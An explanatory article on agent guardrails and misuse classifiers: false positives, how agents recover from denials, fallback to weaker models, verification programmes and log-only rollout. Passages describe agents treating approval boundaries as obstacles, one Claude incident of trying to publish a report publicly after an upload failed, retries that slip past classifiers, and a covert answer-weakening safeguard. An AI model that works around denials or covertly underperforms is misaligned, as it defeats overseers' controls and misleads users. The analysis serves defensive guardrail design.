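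The reviewer in Codex receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. For example, this could help it determine who owns a computing job before the agent cancels it. But it also exposes the reviewer to injected text and to the agent's justifications, which Anthropic chose to withhold from its classifier.

If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more lenient. For example, a user might let the agent write to one more folder or run one specific test command without review.

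### How often agents recover

For a false positive to add only one retry, the guardrail must accept the second attempt. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails do this, using a simulated shop. Some simulated customers tried to talk six AI models into forbidden actions, such as sending a refund to an unapproved email address. Others made similar requests that the shop's policy allowed. Two guardrails checked every call that would change something. When either one blocked a call, it gave the model an explanation and a suggested next step.

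Policy-Guard, which uses a language model to judge each call against the conversation and the policy, initially blocked 322 authorised calls in the legitimate conversations. It later let 175 of them through, so the agent recovered from about 54% of these false positives. Policy-Guard never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 conversations. The agent failed the customer's task in 100 of those conversations.

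Tool-Guard, which applies fixed rules to the shop's records, didn't block any authorised calls. The two guardrails had similar effects on attacks but opposite effects on legitimate requests:

| | No guardrail | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that led to a failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Average change in success on legitimate requests | – | +4.1 points | −5.9 points |

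A failure here means the agent took a forbidden action or didn't complete the legitimate part of the attacker's request. Both guardrails explained their denials, so explanations alone can't account for the difference. An agent can learn from an explanation that it skipped a required step, but the explanation is much less useful if the agent has already done everything the policy requires and the guardrail is wrong.

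*PolicyGuard* (2026), which introduced the language-model method, reports less disruption. Its guardrail increased messages per session by 3% to 13%, compared with 19% to 28% for a version of ToolGuard. Agents resolved blocks within one or two exchanges. But the guardrail also blocked about half as often as ToolGuard in that test, so part of the difference came from agents having fewer denials to resolve.

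*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts whole tasks instead of calls. Its guardrails check for missing inputs, skipped steps and unnecessary calls, and allow the agent two retries. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and 2 of 429 successful tasks into failures.

Naik and colleagues call the second result a false positive rate of 0.5%, but it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.4%. It counts only the tasks that failed because of the guardrails, and the guardrails may have flagged many more harmless calls from which the agent recovered. For an operator who lets agents retry after a denial, the share of tasks lost is the more useful figure because it accounts for recovery.

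Some tasks can't be completed without an action the guardrail forbids. Sankar and colleagues tested their guardrail on DTap, a set of attacks and harmless tasks, and let the agents read records but not change them. Each denial named the rule that had failed and included a hint. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of them required changing records. In telecoms, where few harmless tasks required changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%.

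### Advice compared with enforcement

A guardrail can run the same checks and only tell the agent the results. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with an agent that repairs software bugs. The system first selects three sections of code likely to contain the bug, then checks whether a proposed fix compiles and passes the tests that the bug had caused to fail.

In the enforced version, a fix that failed a check couldn't move on to the next stage. In the advisory version, the agent received the same findings but could ignore them. On 300 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved about 68% without the checks, 72.7% with advice and 81.0% with enforcement. About a third of the improvement therefore came from the information, and the rest from making the agent act on it. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between advice and enforcement was 5.7 to 11.1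 percentage points.

Enforcement also reduced the average cost of a task from 3.4 cents to 1 cent, presumably because the agent wasted less effort on fixes that couldn't work. In one run without the checks, the agent made 19 failed attempts on the wrong file before its budget ran out.

The experiment measured whether the agent fixed bugs, not whether it avoided harm, and two of its three checks were far more reliable than a safety classifier. Blocking a fix that doesn't compile loses nothing because the fix is wrong, but a classifier that blocks a branch deletion may be stopping what the user wanted. Even in this setting, which favoured enforcement, the agent solved 11 tasks only with advice and 42 only with enforcement.

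The result suggests that agents often fail to act on accurate advice. An agent that can disregard a failing test may also disregard a warning about a suspicious web page. An operator should therefore back up any warning about prompt injection with a blocking check.

Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of denial. They wrote customer-service rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and their guardrail blocked any call that broke one. A bare denial said only that the call had not run. A denial with feedback also named the rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks under each condition:

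| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Conversations an AI judge flagged for breaking policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Bare denials reduced task success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Denials with feedback reduced it by 1.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21), but the difference between the two kinds of denial could also be chance (p = 0.13). The evidence that feedback helps agents recover denied actions is stronger (p = 0.02). Most denied actions never went ahead in either condition, which is expected because many were forbidden.

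The largest model did worse with feedback, completing 71.2% of tasks compared with 75.9% with bare denials. But for 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback contained no denials, so feedback can't have caused those failures. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs makes small differences hard to interpret.

Without the guardrail, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 conversations. The guardrail prevented every change that its rules forbade, but the agents completed about 53 fewer tasks when it returned bare denials and about 25 fewer when the denials included feedback. A shop might accept that loss if the forbidden changes were refunds to thieves, but not if the agents had only skipped a minor confirmation.

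### Whether a reason helps the agent get round the block

A reason that helps a well-behaved agent correct its request might also help another agent achieve the forbidden result in a different way, even if that agent isn't malicious. Trębacz and colleagues note that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

An agent that looks for alternatives after a failure may try something more dangerous. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says that auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do next. An ordinary error prompted Claude's attempt, but a denial could have the same effect.

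Every new attempt also gives the classifier another chance to miss. If Claude Code's classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Its errors on similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but the risk is a good reason to limit repeated denials. In the AgentDojo experiments described earlier, some attacks succeeded only when a guardrail was present, possibly because a block had led the agent to take a different action.

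Both companies tell the agent not to work around a denial. OpenAI tells it not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, and to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" or else ask the user. The agent may not follow this instruction, so preventing workarounds depends on the guardrail reviewing the next attempt too. The guardrail can't stop a workaround that uses a kind of action it doesn't review, like the file edits in the stress test of auto mode. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game its reviewer.

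A useful reason includes the missing requirement and the legitimate next step, but not how the classifier recognises danger. For the old branches, it could read, "This command affects a shared server. Ask the user which branches to delete." The agent gains little from this reason if it doesn't then ask the user.

Detailed reasons are safest when the guardrail checks facts that the agent can't alter. Sankar and colleagues' guardrail looks up an order's owner in the shop's database, so an agent that knows the rule still can't satisfy it with a false claim. A language model that judges the agent's account of events is easier to mislead, and the agent could learn from a detailed reason which claim to make. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, which limits this risk.

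There is little direct evidence on how often giving reasons for a denial leads to evasion. In the Lean experiment, the AI judge flagged slightly more conversations with feedback than with bare denials, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The judge was also one of the models under test, and it sometimes flagged conversations by mistake. All five models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to more capable agents that are better at finding alternatives.

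A guardrail could propose a permitted action itself, so that the agent has less need to search for one. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a small change to a denied call and proves that the rules allow the new version. For example, it can redirect a refund to the order's original payment method. They ran it on 1,613 recorded denials. An incorrect value in the call caused 252 of these, and the program found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown. Most of the other denials required something that no edit to the call could supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval.

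## Switching flagged requests to a weaker model

A warning prevents harm only if its reader wants to avoid that harm. A programmer about to delete the wrong branches would usually want to know. Someone who asks a model to write ransomware already knows what ransomware does, so all they learn from a warning is that their wording triggers the classifier. Under the cost rule from earlier, a warning that prevents no harm is always worse than logging the flag and letting the request through, because legitimate users still have to read the warning.

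Asking people to confirm that they have a good reason has the same weakness, since an attacker will also confirm it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A notice might deter someone who is merely curious, but it is least likely to deter the people who could do the most damage. Providers therefore enforce misuse classifiers without asking the user.

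Refusing every flagged request would stop a lot of legitimate work, because safe and dangerous research can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Falling back to a weaker model is a middle option between a warning and a refusal, since a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets the weaker model's answer.

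### How much a weaker answer costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refusal harms a legitimate user by 10 units and a weaker answer harms them by 2. An attacker could do 1,000 units of harm using the strong model and 100 using the weaker one. If anyone can buy access to the weaker model, the attacker can use it directly, so refusing a harmful request and switching it to the weaker model each prevent 900 units of harm. Refusing is better than answering with the strong model when the chance that a flagged request is harmful exceeds 10/910, or 1.1%, while switching is better once that chance exceeds 2/902, or 0.22%.

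Fallback therefore lets an operator act on flags that are about a fifth as likely to be right. On these assumptions, it is also better than refusal at any level of risk, because it prevents the same harm and inconveniences legitimate users less. Refusal could be better if attackers had no other access to the weaker model, or if the weaker model's answer would be just as harmful.

A weaker answer hurts some users much more than others. Someone who wants help reading a blood test may not notice the difference, but a researcher who chose the strongest model because the weaker one had already failed may get nothing useful.

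Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of the average loss. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, but Mythos has looser ones and is only for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Some of that gap could be chance, but it is an average over all the tasks, including any that triggered no classifier, so the loss on the affected tasks was probably larger. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, the same score it would have received for refusing.

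### Fable 5 and its biology classifier

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model it made available to everyone. It had restricted an earlier one to selected partners because of that model's hacking ability. In its launch post, Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as possible, even if the safeguards were too broad. An older model, Opus 4.8, therefore answered most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as requests the classifiers flagged for hacking or distillation.

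In August, Anthropic said the launch version of the classifier blocked almost all biology queries. The company had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Such a broad classifier would have been much harder to justify if each flag had led to a refusal, because a student asking how cells divide might have received no answer.

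Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines correct and mistaken flags, and its denominator includes sessions on any subject, so it isn't a false positive rate. If 3 sessions in 100 involved biology and all of them fell back to the weaker model, the overall figure could still be below 5%, while biologists would see a fallback every time they used the model for biology.

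On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define which biology requests are in scope, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The launch version had blocked many requests that were very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and the update narrowed this safety margin.

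Fallbacks fell by 85%, but the false positive rate may have fallen by more or less than that. The table shows two ways a hypothetical 1,000 fallbacks could have dropped to 150 if people kept sending the same requests.

| | Before | After, with every correct flag kept | After, with half the correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 100 | 50 |
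| False positives | 900 | 50 | 100 |
| Fall in false positive rate | – | 94% | 89% |

In the last column, the update lets through 50 harmful requests that the old classifier caught, but the headline figure is the same. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful purposes), but it didn't publish a miss rate for either version. It gave more evidence when it launched the cyber classifiers, reporting that over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had found no jailbreak that worked across many tasks.

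In September, Anthropic instead described the 85% as a reduction in how often the classifiers flag benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That is closer to a drop in the false positive rate, but it leaves out professional research. Fable still redirected dual-use requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, and Anthropic treats those flags as correct even when the person asking is a vaccine researcher. If a false positive is any harmless request that a classifier flags, the rate for professional biologists may have barely changed.

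Anthropic reported that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the earlier safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Allowing these requests reduces the number of flags even if the classifier becomes no more accurate.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two categories accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cyber. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would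 mean the reduction came from more accurate classification rather than from missing more harmful requests, but the block rates alone can't confirm this.

### Weaker answers without a notice

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, hidden from users, for requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train the largest language models. When Fable detected such a request, it gave a deliberately weaker answer itself instead of passing the request to Opus. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the description of this safeguard from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanied the launch. Anthropic listed several possible ways to weaken the answers, including changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and lightly retraining it.

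Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on June 10, the day after the launch, that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard visible.

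In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, it said, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The first part of this argument is sound. An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows the request was flagged and can keep rewording it until no notice appears. To resist this, a classifier has to flag the reworded versions too, and some of those will resemble harmless requests. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell whether a request passed or got a weakened answer, so the classifier can flag a narrower range of requests.

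But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another company's model or complain. Without a notice, a researcher might test a method using Fable's deliberately poor code and conclude that the method doesn't work. The user also can't report the mistake, so the developer loses an important way to learn that its classifier is wrong. Outsiders couldn't check the claim that there were very few false positives.

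The doubt also extends beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who works on language models and gets a bad answer has to wonder whether the model failed or was deliberately limited. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling" in a post that Goldman quotes. Interconnects accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible cyber and biology filters, even very sensitive ones, but asked why the company hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too.

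Telling users when they are getting a weaker answer doesn't resolve every objection, because some concern whether a company should restrict work that competes with its own. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

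Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers, but by September it listed frontier model development among the categories with few false positives. A visible classifier may therefore not need to be very broad, at least after three months of work. False positives could also be low because few people make requests about frontier model development.

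### The rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic now uses fallback on its Opus models too, and sets the rules for each model according to what it can do:

| Type of flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 answers |
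| Some frontier model development | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Refusal | Refusal |

When a toxicology question is switched from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, it goes to a model that would have handled it if the user had asked that model directly. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of carrying out the long research projects that could lead to serious biological risks.

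Anthropic doesn't explain why it refuses attempts to extract a model's reasoning instead of sending them to a weaker model. A likely reason is that a weaker Claude model's reasoning would also be useful to a competitor. The refusals can affect ordinary developers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a common trigger is an application that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. Anthropic doesn't recommend sending the same prompt to another model, so the developer has to change the prompt.

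Users can't turn off the classifiers, but they can turn off automatic switching so that a flag pauses the conversation instead. A pause could suit someone running a long job who doesn't want a weaker model to continue it unsupervised.

A single flag can also affect later messages. If the user switches back to the stronger model, the original request is still in the history and may trigger the classifier again. The user may not have written the text that caused the flag, because the classifiers also check files, web search results and everything else the model reads. An agent that opens a security report during a routine task could therefore be switched to a weaker model.

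### Why API customers have to turn fallback on

Companies that build software on Claude use its API, an interface through which programs send requests to the model. Fallback is off by default in the API, so flagged requests are refused unless the developer has configured an alternative. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for this default, but an automatic switch could cause problems for a business. The business may have approved only one model after testing, its requests may use features that the weaker model lacks, and it has to pay for the second model's answer.

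Fallback to the weaker model is off by default, so false positives cause more trouble for developers who don't know they have to turn it on. A refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, so software that monitors only for errors won't detect it. Developers also have to set fallback on every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that retry buttons and subagents often create their own requests and can leave the setting out. Even with fallback configured, the customer gets a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded.

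Developers can let Anthropic choose the weaker model or list up to three models themselves. After a fallback, the API usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals when the flagged text is still in the history, but after a false positive it also keeps harmless follow-up questions on the weaker model. Those later responses don't contain the usual marker for a switch, so the developer has to check the model name in each response.

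### Who pays for a mistaken flag

When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic wouldn't charge for input if a classifier blocked a request before the model had produced any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for some of these refusals:

| Reason for the refusal | Charge if the model has produced no output |
|---|---|
| Cyber | No |
| Other general harms | No |
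| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier model development | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Yes |

If the block comes after the answer has started, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial output in every category.

If a customer sends Fable 5.1 a harmless biology question with 100,000 tokens of uncached research papers and it is refused, the refusal costs $1 at $10 per million input tokens. The customer then pays for Opus 5's answer as well. A cyber question of the same length would cost nothing if the classifier blocked it before any output.

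Anthropic says it charges for refused requests in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge does little to deter a determined individual, who could try 10,000 versions of a 1,000-token request for about $100. It matters more to operations that send far more requests, such as distillation through thousands of fake accounts.

Anthropic justifies its choice of categories by their false positives, but its help page for users refers to the lowest false positive rates, while its developer documentation refers to low volumes. The two measures can differ widely. A classifier that flagged 50 out of 100 harmless requests would have a false positive rate of 50% but a volume of only 50. Anthropic gives no figures for either. Because it treats dual-use biology flags as correct, a virologist doing legitimate work may pay for refusals that Anthropic doesn't count as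 false positives.

Anthropic compensates customers for one hidden cost of switching. In a long conversation, the earlier text is cached so that customers don't pay full price to process it again. Each model needs its own cache, and filling a new one costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading an existing one costs a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that removes this extra charge. Developers who write their own retry system have to claim it within five minutes.

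### How OpenAI reroutes cyber requests

OpenAI introduced a similar system with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no percentage.

At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program notified users about rerouting, although API logs recorded which model had answered. OpenAI said other versions would get the notice within days. Until then, some users could have received a weaker model's answer without realising it, though this was due to a delay in adding notices rather than a policy of hiding the switch.

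The early checks also applied to whole accounts. This can help catch an attacker who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, but it makes a false positive last much longer. A user whose account OpenAI had flagged by mistake had to join its verification programme to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began holding flagged requests while an automated system checks them again. If the answer passes, the user receives it from the original model, so a false positive causes only a delay. If it fails, the user gets a refusal. The user may also have the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI doesn't switch models silently. Many legitimate users would probably prefer a short wait to a weaker answer, especially for difficult work.

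This version keeps account-level checks. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra check on all its requests to the affected models, including those unrelated to security or biology. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a developer's blog post, collects complaints that words such as "token" or "scan" triggered warnings and that flags persisted across unrelated sessions. These complaints are evidence that such errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

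### Letting verified users through

A better classifier can't remove every false positive, because the text of a request may not contain the information that matters. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security | Block, until better access controls exist |
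| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a known vulnerability | Allow |

Someone hired to test a company's defences and a criminal who wants to rob the company may need the same help. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A verification programme collects that information in advance and gives approved users looser safeguards.

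Verification works by identifying a group of users with a lower base rate of attackers. Suppose that 1% of people who ask for help breaking into a system are attackers, but only 0.01% of verified users who ask are. Under the invented figures from earlier, switching to the weaker model is worthwhile when the chance that the user is an attacker exceeds 0.22%. The operator should therefore switch models for the general public but not for verified users, even if the wording of the request is identical.

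Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. In September, the cyber programme covered certain Opus and Sonnet models, and only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models available to security teams. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Anthropic had recently expanded both programmes. Approval for biology relaxes only the biology safeguards, so a verified drug researcher still can't use the model to write exploits.

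In OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Approved users still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies. The newer access tiers are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks such as security tests. OpenAI says in its blog post that approval for Blue doesn't include Red.

Looser safeguards make a verified account valuable to steal. OpenAI's checks for individuals with Daybreak access therefore include hardware security keys, which are physical devices that help prove who is signing in. The keys protect against a stolen password but not against an approved user who misuses the model, so the provider still needs to monitor verified accounts.

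Verification also takes effort, and some legitimate users won't qualify. Anthropic's life sciences programme is for organisations, which leaves out students and researchers working alone. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, approval for Daybreak Blue typically takes several business days, too long for someone responding to an attack in progress. It also reports that OpenAI's verification process sometimes blocked the same accounts that were experiencing false positives, so those users couldn't use the official way to correct a mistaken flag.

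## How opt-in enforcement works in practice

An operator who doesn't yet know how often a classifier is wrong can start it in log-only mode, where false positives don't interrupt anyone, and turn on blocking later. The operator usually runs the classifier on live traffic, has people label what it flagged, and narrows the rule to remove common false positives. The operator then turns on blocking for a small group of users and extends it to everyone else if it causes little trouble.

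Security teams worked this way long before AI agents. Intrusion detection systems only raise alarms, while intrusion prevention systems can also drop suspicious traffic, so a cautious company has a new rule only raise alarms at first. Web developers can do the same with a content security policy, which lists the sources a page may load scripts from. In report-only mode, the browser reports each violation but still loads the script, so developers can find legitimate scripts missing from the list before enforcement breaks the page for visitors.

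### From a log entry to a block

Speakeasy supports most of these steps in its product for policing agents. By default, a policy records its findings without interrupting the session, but an administrator can set it to warn or deny. The administrator can write a policy in plain language, such as a ban on deleting production data, and have a language model check each message against it. Before the policy goes live, the administrator can replay recent sessions and mark each result as correct, a false positive or a miss, and the product keeps these marks as a scorecard.

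An administrator can narrow a policy that flags too much in two ways. A detection scope limits what the policy examines, for instance to shell commands. An exclusion leaves the check in place but hides particular findings, such as those from a shared test account. The administrator can then apply an enforcing policy to named people or job roles before extending it to more people.

The scorecard uses the same sessions after every edit, so administrators can easily compare two wordings. But an administrator who keeps rewording a rule until those sessions produce no false positives has fitted the rule to those sessions, and it may do much worse on new work. The labels that justify blocking should therefore come from calls made after the last change to the rule. A pilot limited to programmers who rarely touch a server also can't measure how often a rule would interrupt the people who run the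 servers.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a similar process for AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running agents. Tool calls pass through a gateway, where a policy engine decides which ones to allow. Log-only policies run on the same calls as active policies but don't affect the decision. For each log-only policy, AWS counts "decision flips", the calls whose outcome would have changed if the policy had been active. This is more useful than counting every match, because a policy may match a call that another policy already denies.

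AWS treats a sustained zero in this count as the main sign that an operator can safely activate a policy. A zero suggests that the policy won't disrupt current traffic, but a policy that never detects anything would also produce a zero. A working policy will produce flips whenever it catches something, so someone still has to read them.

The count also depends on which other policies are active. AgentCore denies any call that no active policy permits. Suppose a team writes two log-only policies, one that permits refunds and another that forbids refunds above $500. The $500 limit will show no flips, because AgentCore is already denying every refund. Once the team activates the permission, the limit may start to show flips, so the team should check the log again before activating the limit.

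For detectors that return a score, AWS suggests starting with a threshold such as 0.7 and collecting data for days or weeks. An operator without a labelled test set can then label samples of requests with high, medium and low scores. AWS says in one place that scores are recorded for every request, and in another that they are recorded only for requests that matched the policy. If the log contains only matches, an operator who starts at 0.7 can't see which additional requests a threshold of 0.65 would match. Setting a very low threshold in log-only mode avoids this problem.

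### How much a clean log proves

Suppose a classifier checks n harmless calls and flags none. If its actual false positive rate is f and its errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a classifier flags none of 300 harmless calls, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless calls with no false flags, about 4,700 with one, or about 6,300 with two.

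A busy company may collect 3,000 calls in an hour from only 30 sessions. If a classifier tends to be wrong about a whole session at once, the operator effectively has 30 observations. Even if none of those sessions contains a false block, up to about 10% of all sessions still could. Spreading the sample over many users and kinds of work makes it much more informative.

Reviewers can count false positives by reading only the flagged calls, but to count misses they would have to read all the unflagged ones too. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a log of 3,000 calls contains about three dangerous ones. Even if the classifier caught all three, its miss rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence takes 59 dangerous calls with no misses, which means logging about 59,000 calls at this base rate.

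An operator can't learn much about what a classifier misses by reading a random sample of unflagged calls. If a reviewer reads 1,000 and finds nothing dangerous, up to 0.3% of unflagged calls could still be dangerous. That is three times the assumed base rate, so the classifier could be missing every dangerous call. The operator has to rely mainly on planted attacks, past incidents and test sets with known answers, although these may not resemble the next real attack.

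The log provides direct evidence of precision. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, blocking is better than logging when more than about 1% of flags are correct. If reviewers label 100 flags and find 15 correct, the case for blocking is strong even though 85 are wrong. If they label 300 and find none correct, the 3/n rule puts precision below about 1%, and the operator should narrow what gets flagged or keep logging.

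Some rules cover events so rare that the log contains no flags. Blocking can still make sense if the rule catches planted examples, because it will hardly ever interrupt anyone. But a log can't show how agents will react to being blocked, so the operator should begin with a small group.

### Why the defaults differ

Cisco's *Tuning*, part of the manual for its DefenseClaw guardrail, recommends starting in observe mode, which records alerts without blocking, and switching to action mode after adjusting the rules. DefenseClaw ranks findings from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). With the standard policy file, action mode blocks when a finding is ranked 3 (high) or above, while a finding ranked 2 (medium) only raises an alert.

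Severity measures how bad an action would be, while the decision to block also depends on how likely the flag is to be right. Cisco's suggestions for a rule that matches too much include lowering its severity and tightening its pattern. Lowering the severity stops the wrongful blocks, but it also makes a dangerous action look minor to anyone reading the alerts. Tightening the pattern avoids this problem.

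Azure's annotate-only setting and Model Armor's inspect-only setting, described earlier, work much like observe mode. With annotation, the developer's own software has to handle the flag, and it may do nothing.

Unlike Speakeasy, AgentCore enforces a new policy immediately by default, unless the policy's author sets it to log-only. This may be because AgentCore's policies began as authorisation rules, such as a limit on the size of a refund. A company that writes an exact rule like that usually wants it to apply at once. A trial period matters much more for a detector that guesses whether a message is a prompt injection.

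The current defaults don't follow this distinction, however. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (June 2026) announced that policies could also use detectors for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. A policy that blocks messages with a violence score above 0.7 now enforces by default, just as a refund limit does. AWS says this is so that existing policies keep working as before. Speakeasy also ignores the distinction, but its policies only log by default, whether they search for card numbers or ask a language model for a judgement.

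A Speakeasy customer who forgets to change the default setting has no protection, while an AWS customer who forgets may block live traffic with an untested filter. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test in log-only mode first to avoid unintended denials.

AgentCore also has a switch for the whole policy engine. When it is set to log-only, even active policies block nothing. A policy's status and enforcement mode are separate fields, so a log-only policy can have the status "ACTIVE", as one does in an example from AWS. Anyone auditing such a system should check both the policy's enforcement mode and the engine's mode, or try a forbidden action in a safe environment.

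### A different response for each rule

A guardrail with many rules doesn't have to treat them all alike. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, studied 28 rule templates from Agent Approve, his company's product for controlling coding agents. Each template has a recommended response. Ten block the action, 14 ask the user and 4 allow it:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
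| Block | Permanently deleting data; force-pushing code; reading or sharing credentials; messaging another person |
| Ask | Deploying to production; writing to a production database; running downloaded code; sending data to an outside server |
| Allow | Moving files to the trash; read-only inspection; pushing to one named repository; messaging one named person on Slack |

Several of the allow rules permit a safer or narrower version of an action that another rule blocks. An agent that can't permanently delete a file can still move it to the trash, so a false positive on the deletion rule does little damage. The rules block messages but only ask about deployments, possibly because nobody can unsend a message, while a team can often reverse a deployment and the user may well have asked for it.

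Beno tested 23 of the block and ask rules on synthetic tool calls. He used decision models, which return a probability for each rule instead of text, and counted a rule as triggered at 0.5 or above. With one-sentence definitions of the rules, the decision model Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of violations but triggered at least one rule on 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). When he added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, it caught 98.2% of violations and triggered at least one rule on 12 of the 252 harmless actions (4.8%).

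Jev's false positive rate for each rule was much lower, at 2.49% before the change and 0.83% after. But every action is checked against 23 rules, and one false flag is enough to interrupt it. Beno therefore recommends measuring interruptions per action. An operator who approves the rules one at a time, each with a low false positive rate, could still end up with a guardrail that interrupts people more often than they will tolerate.

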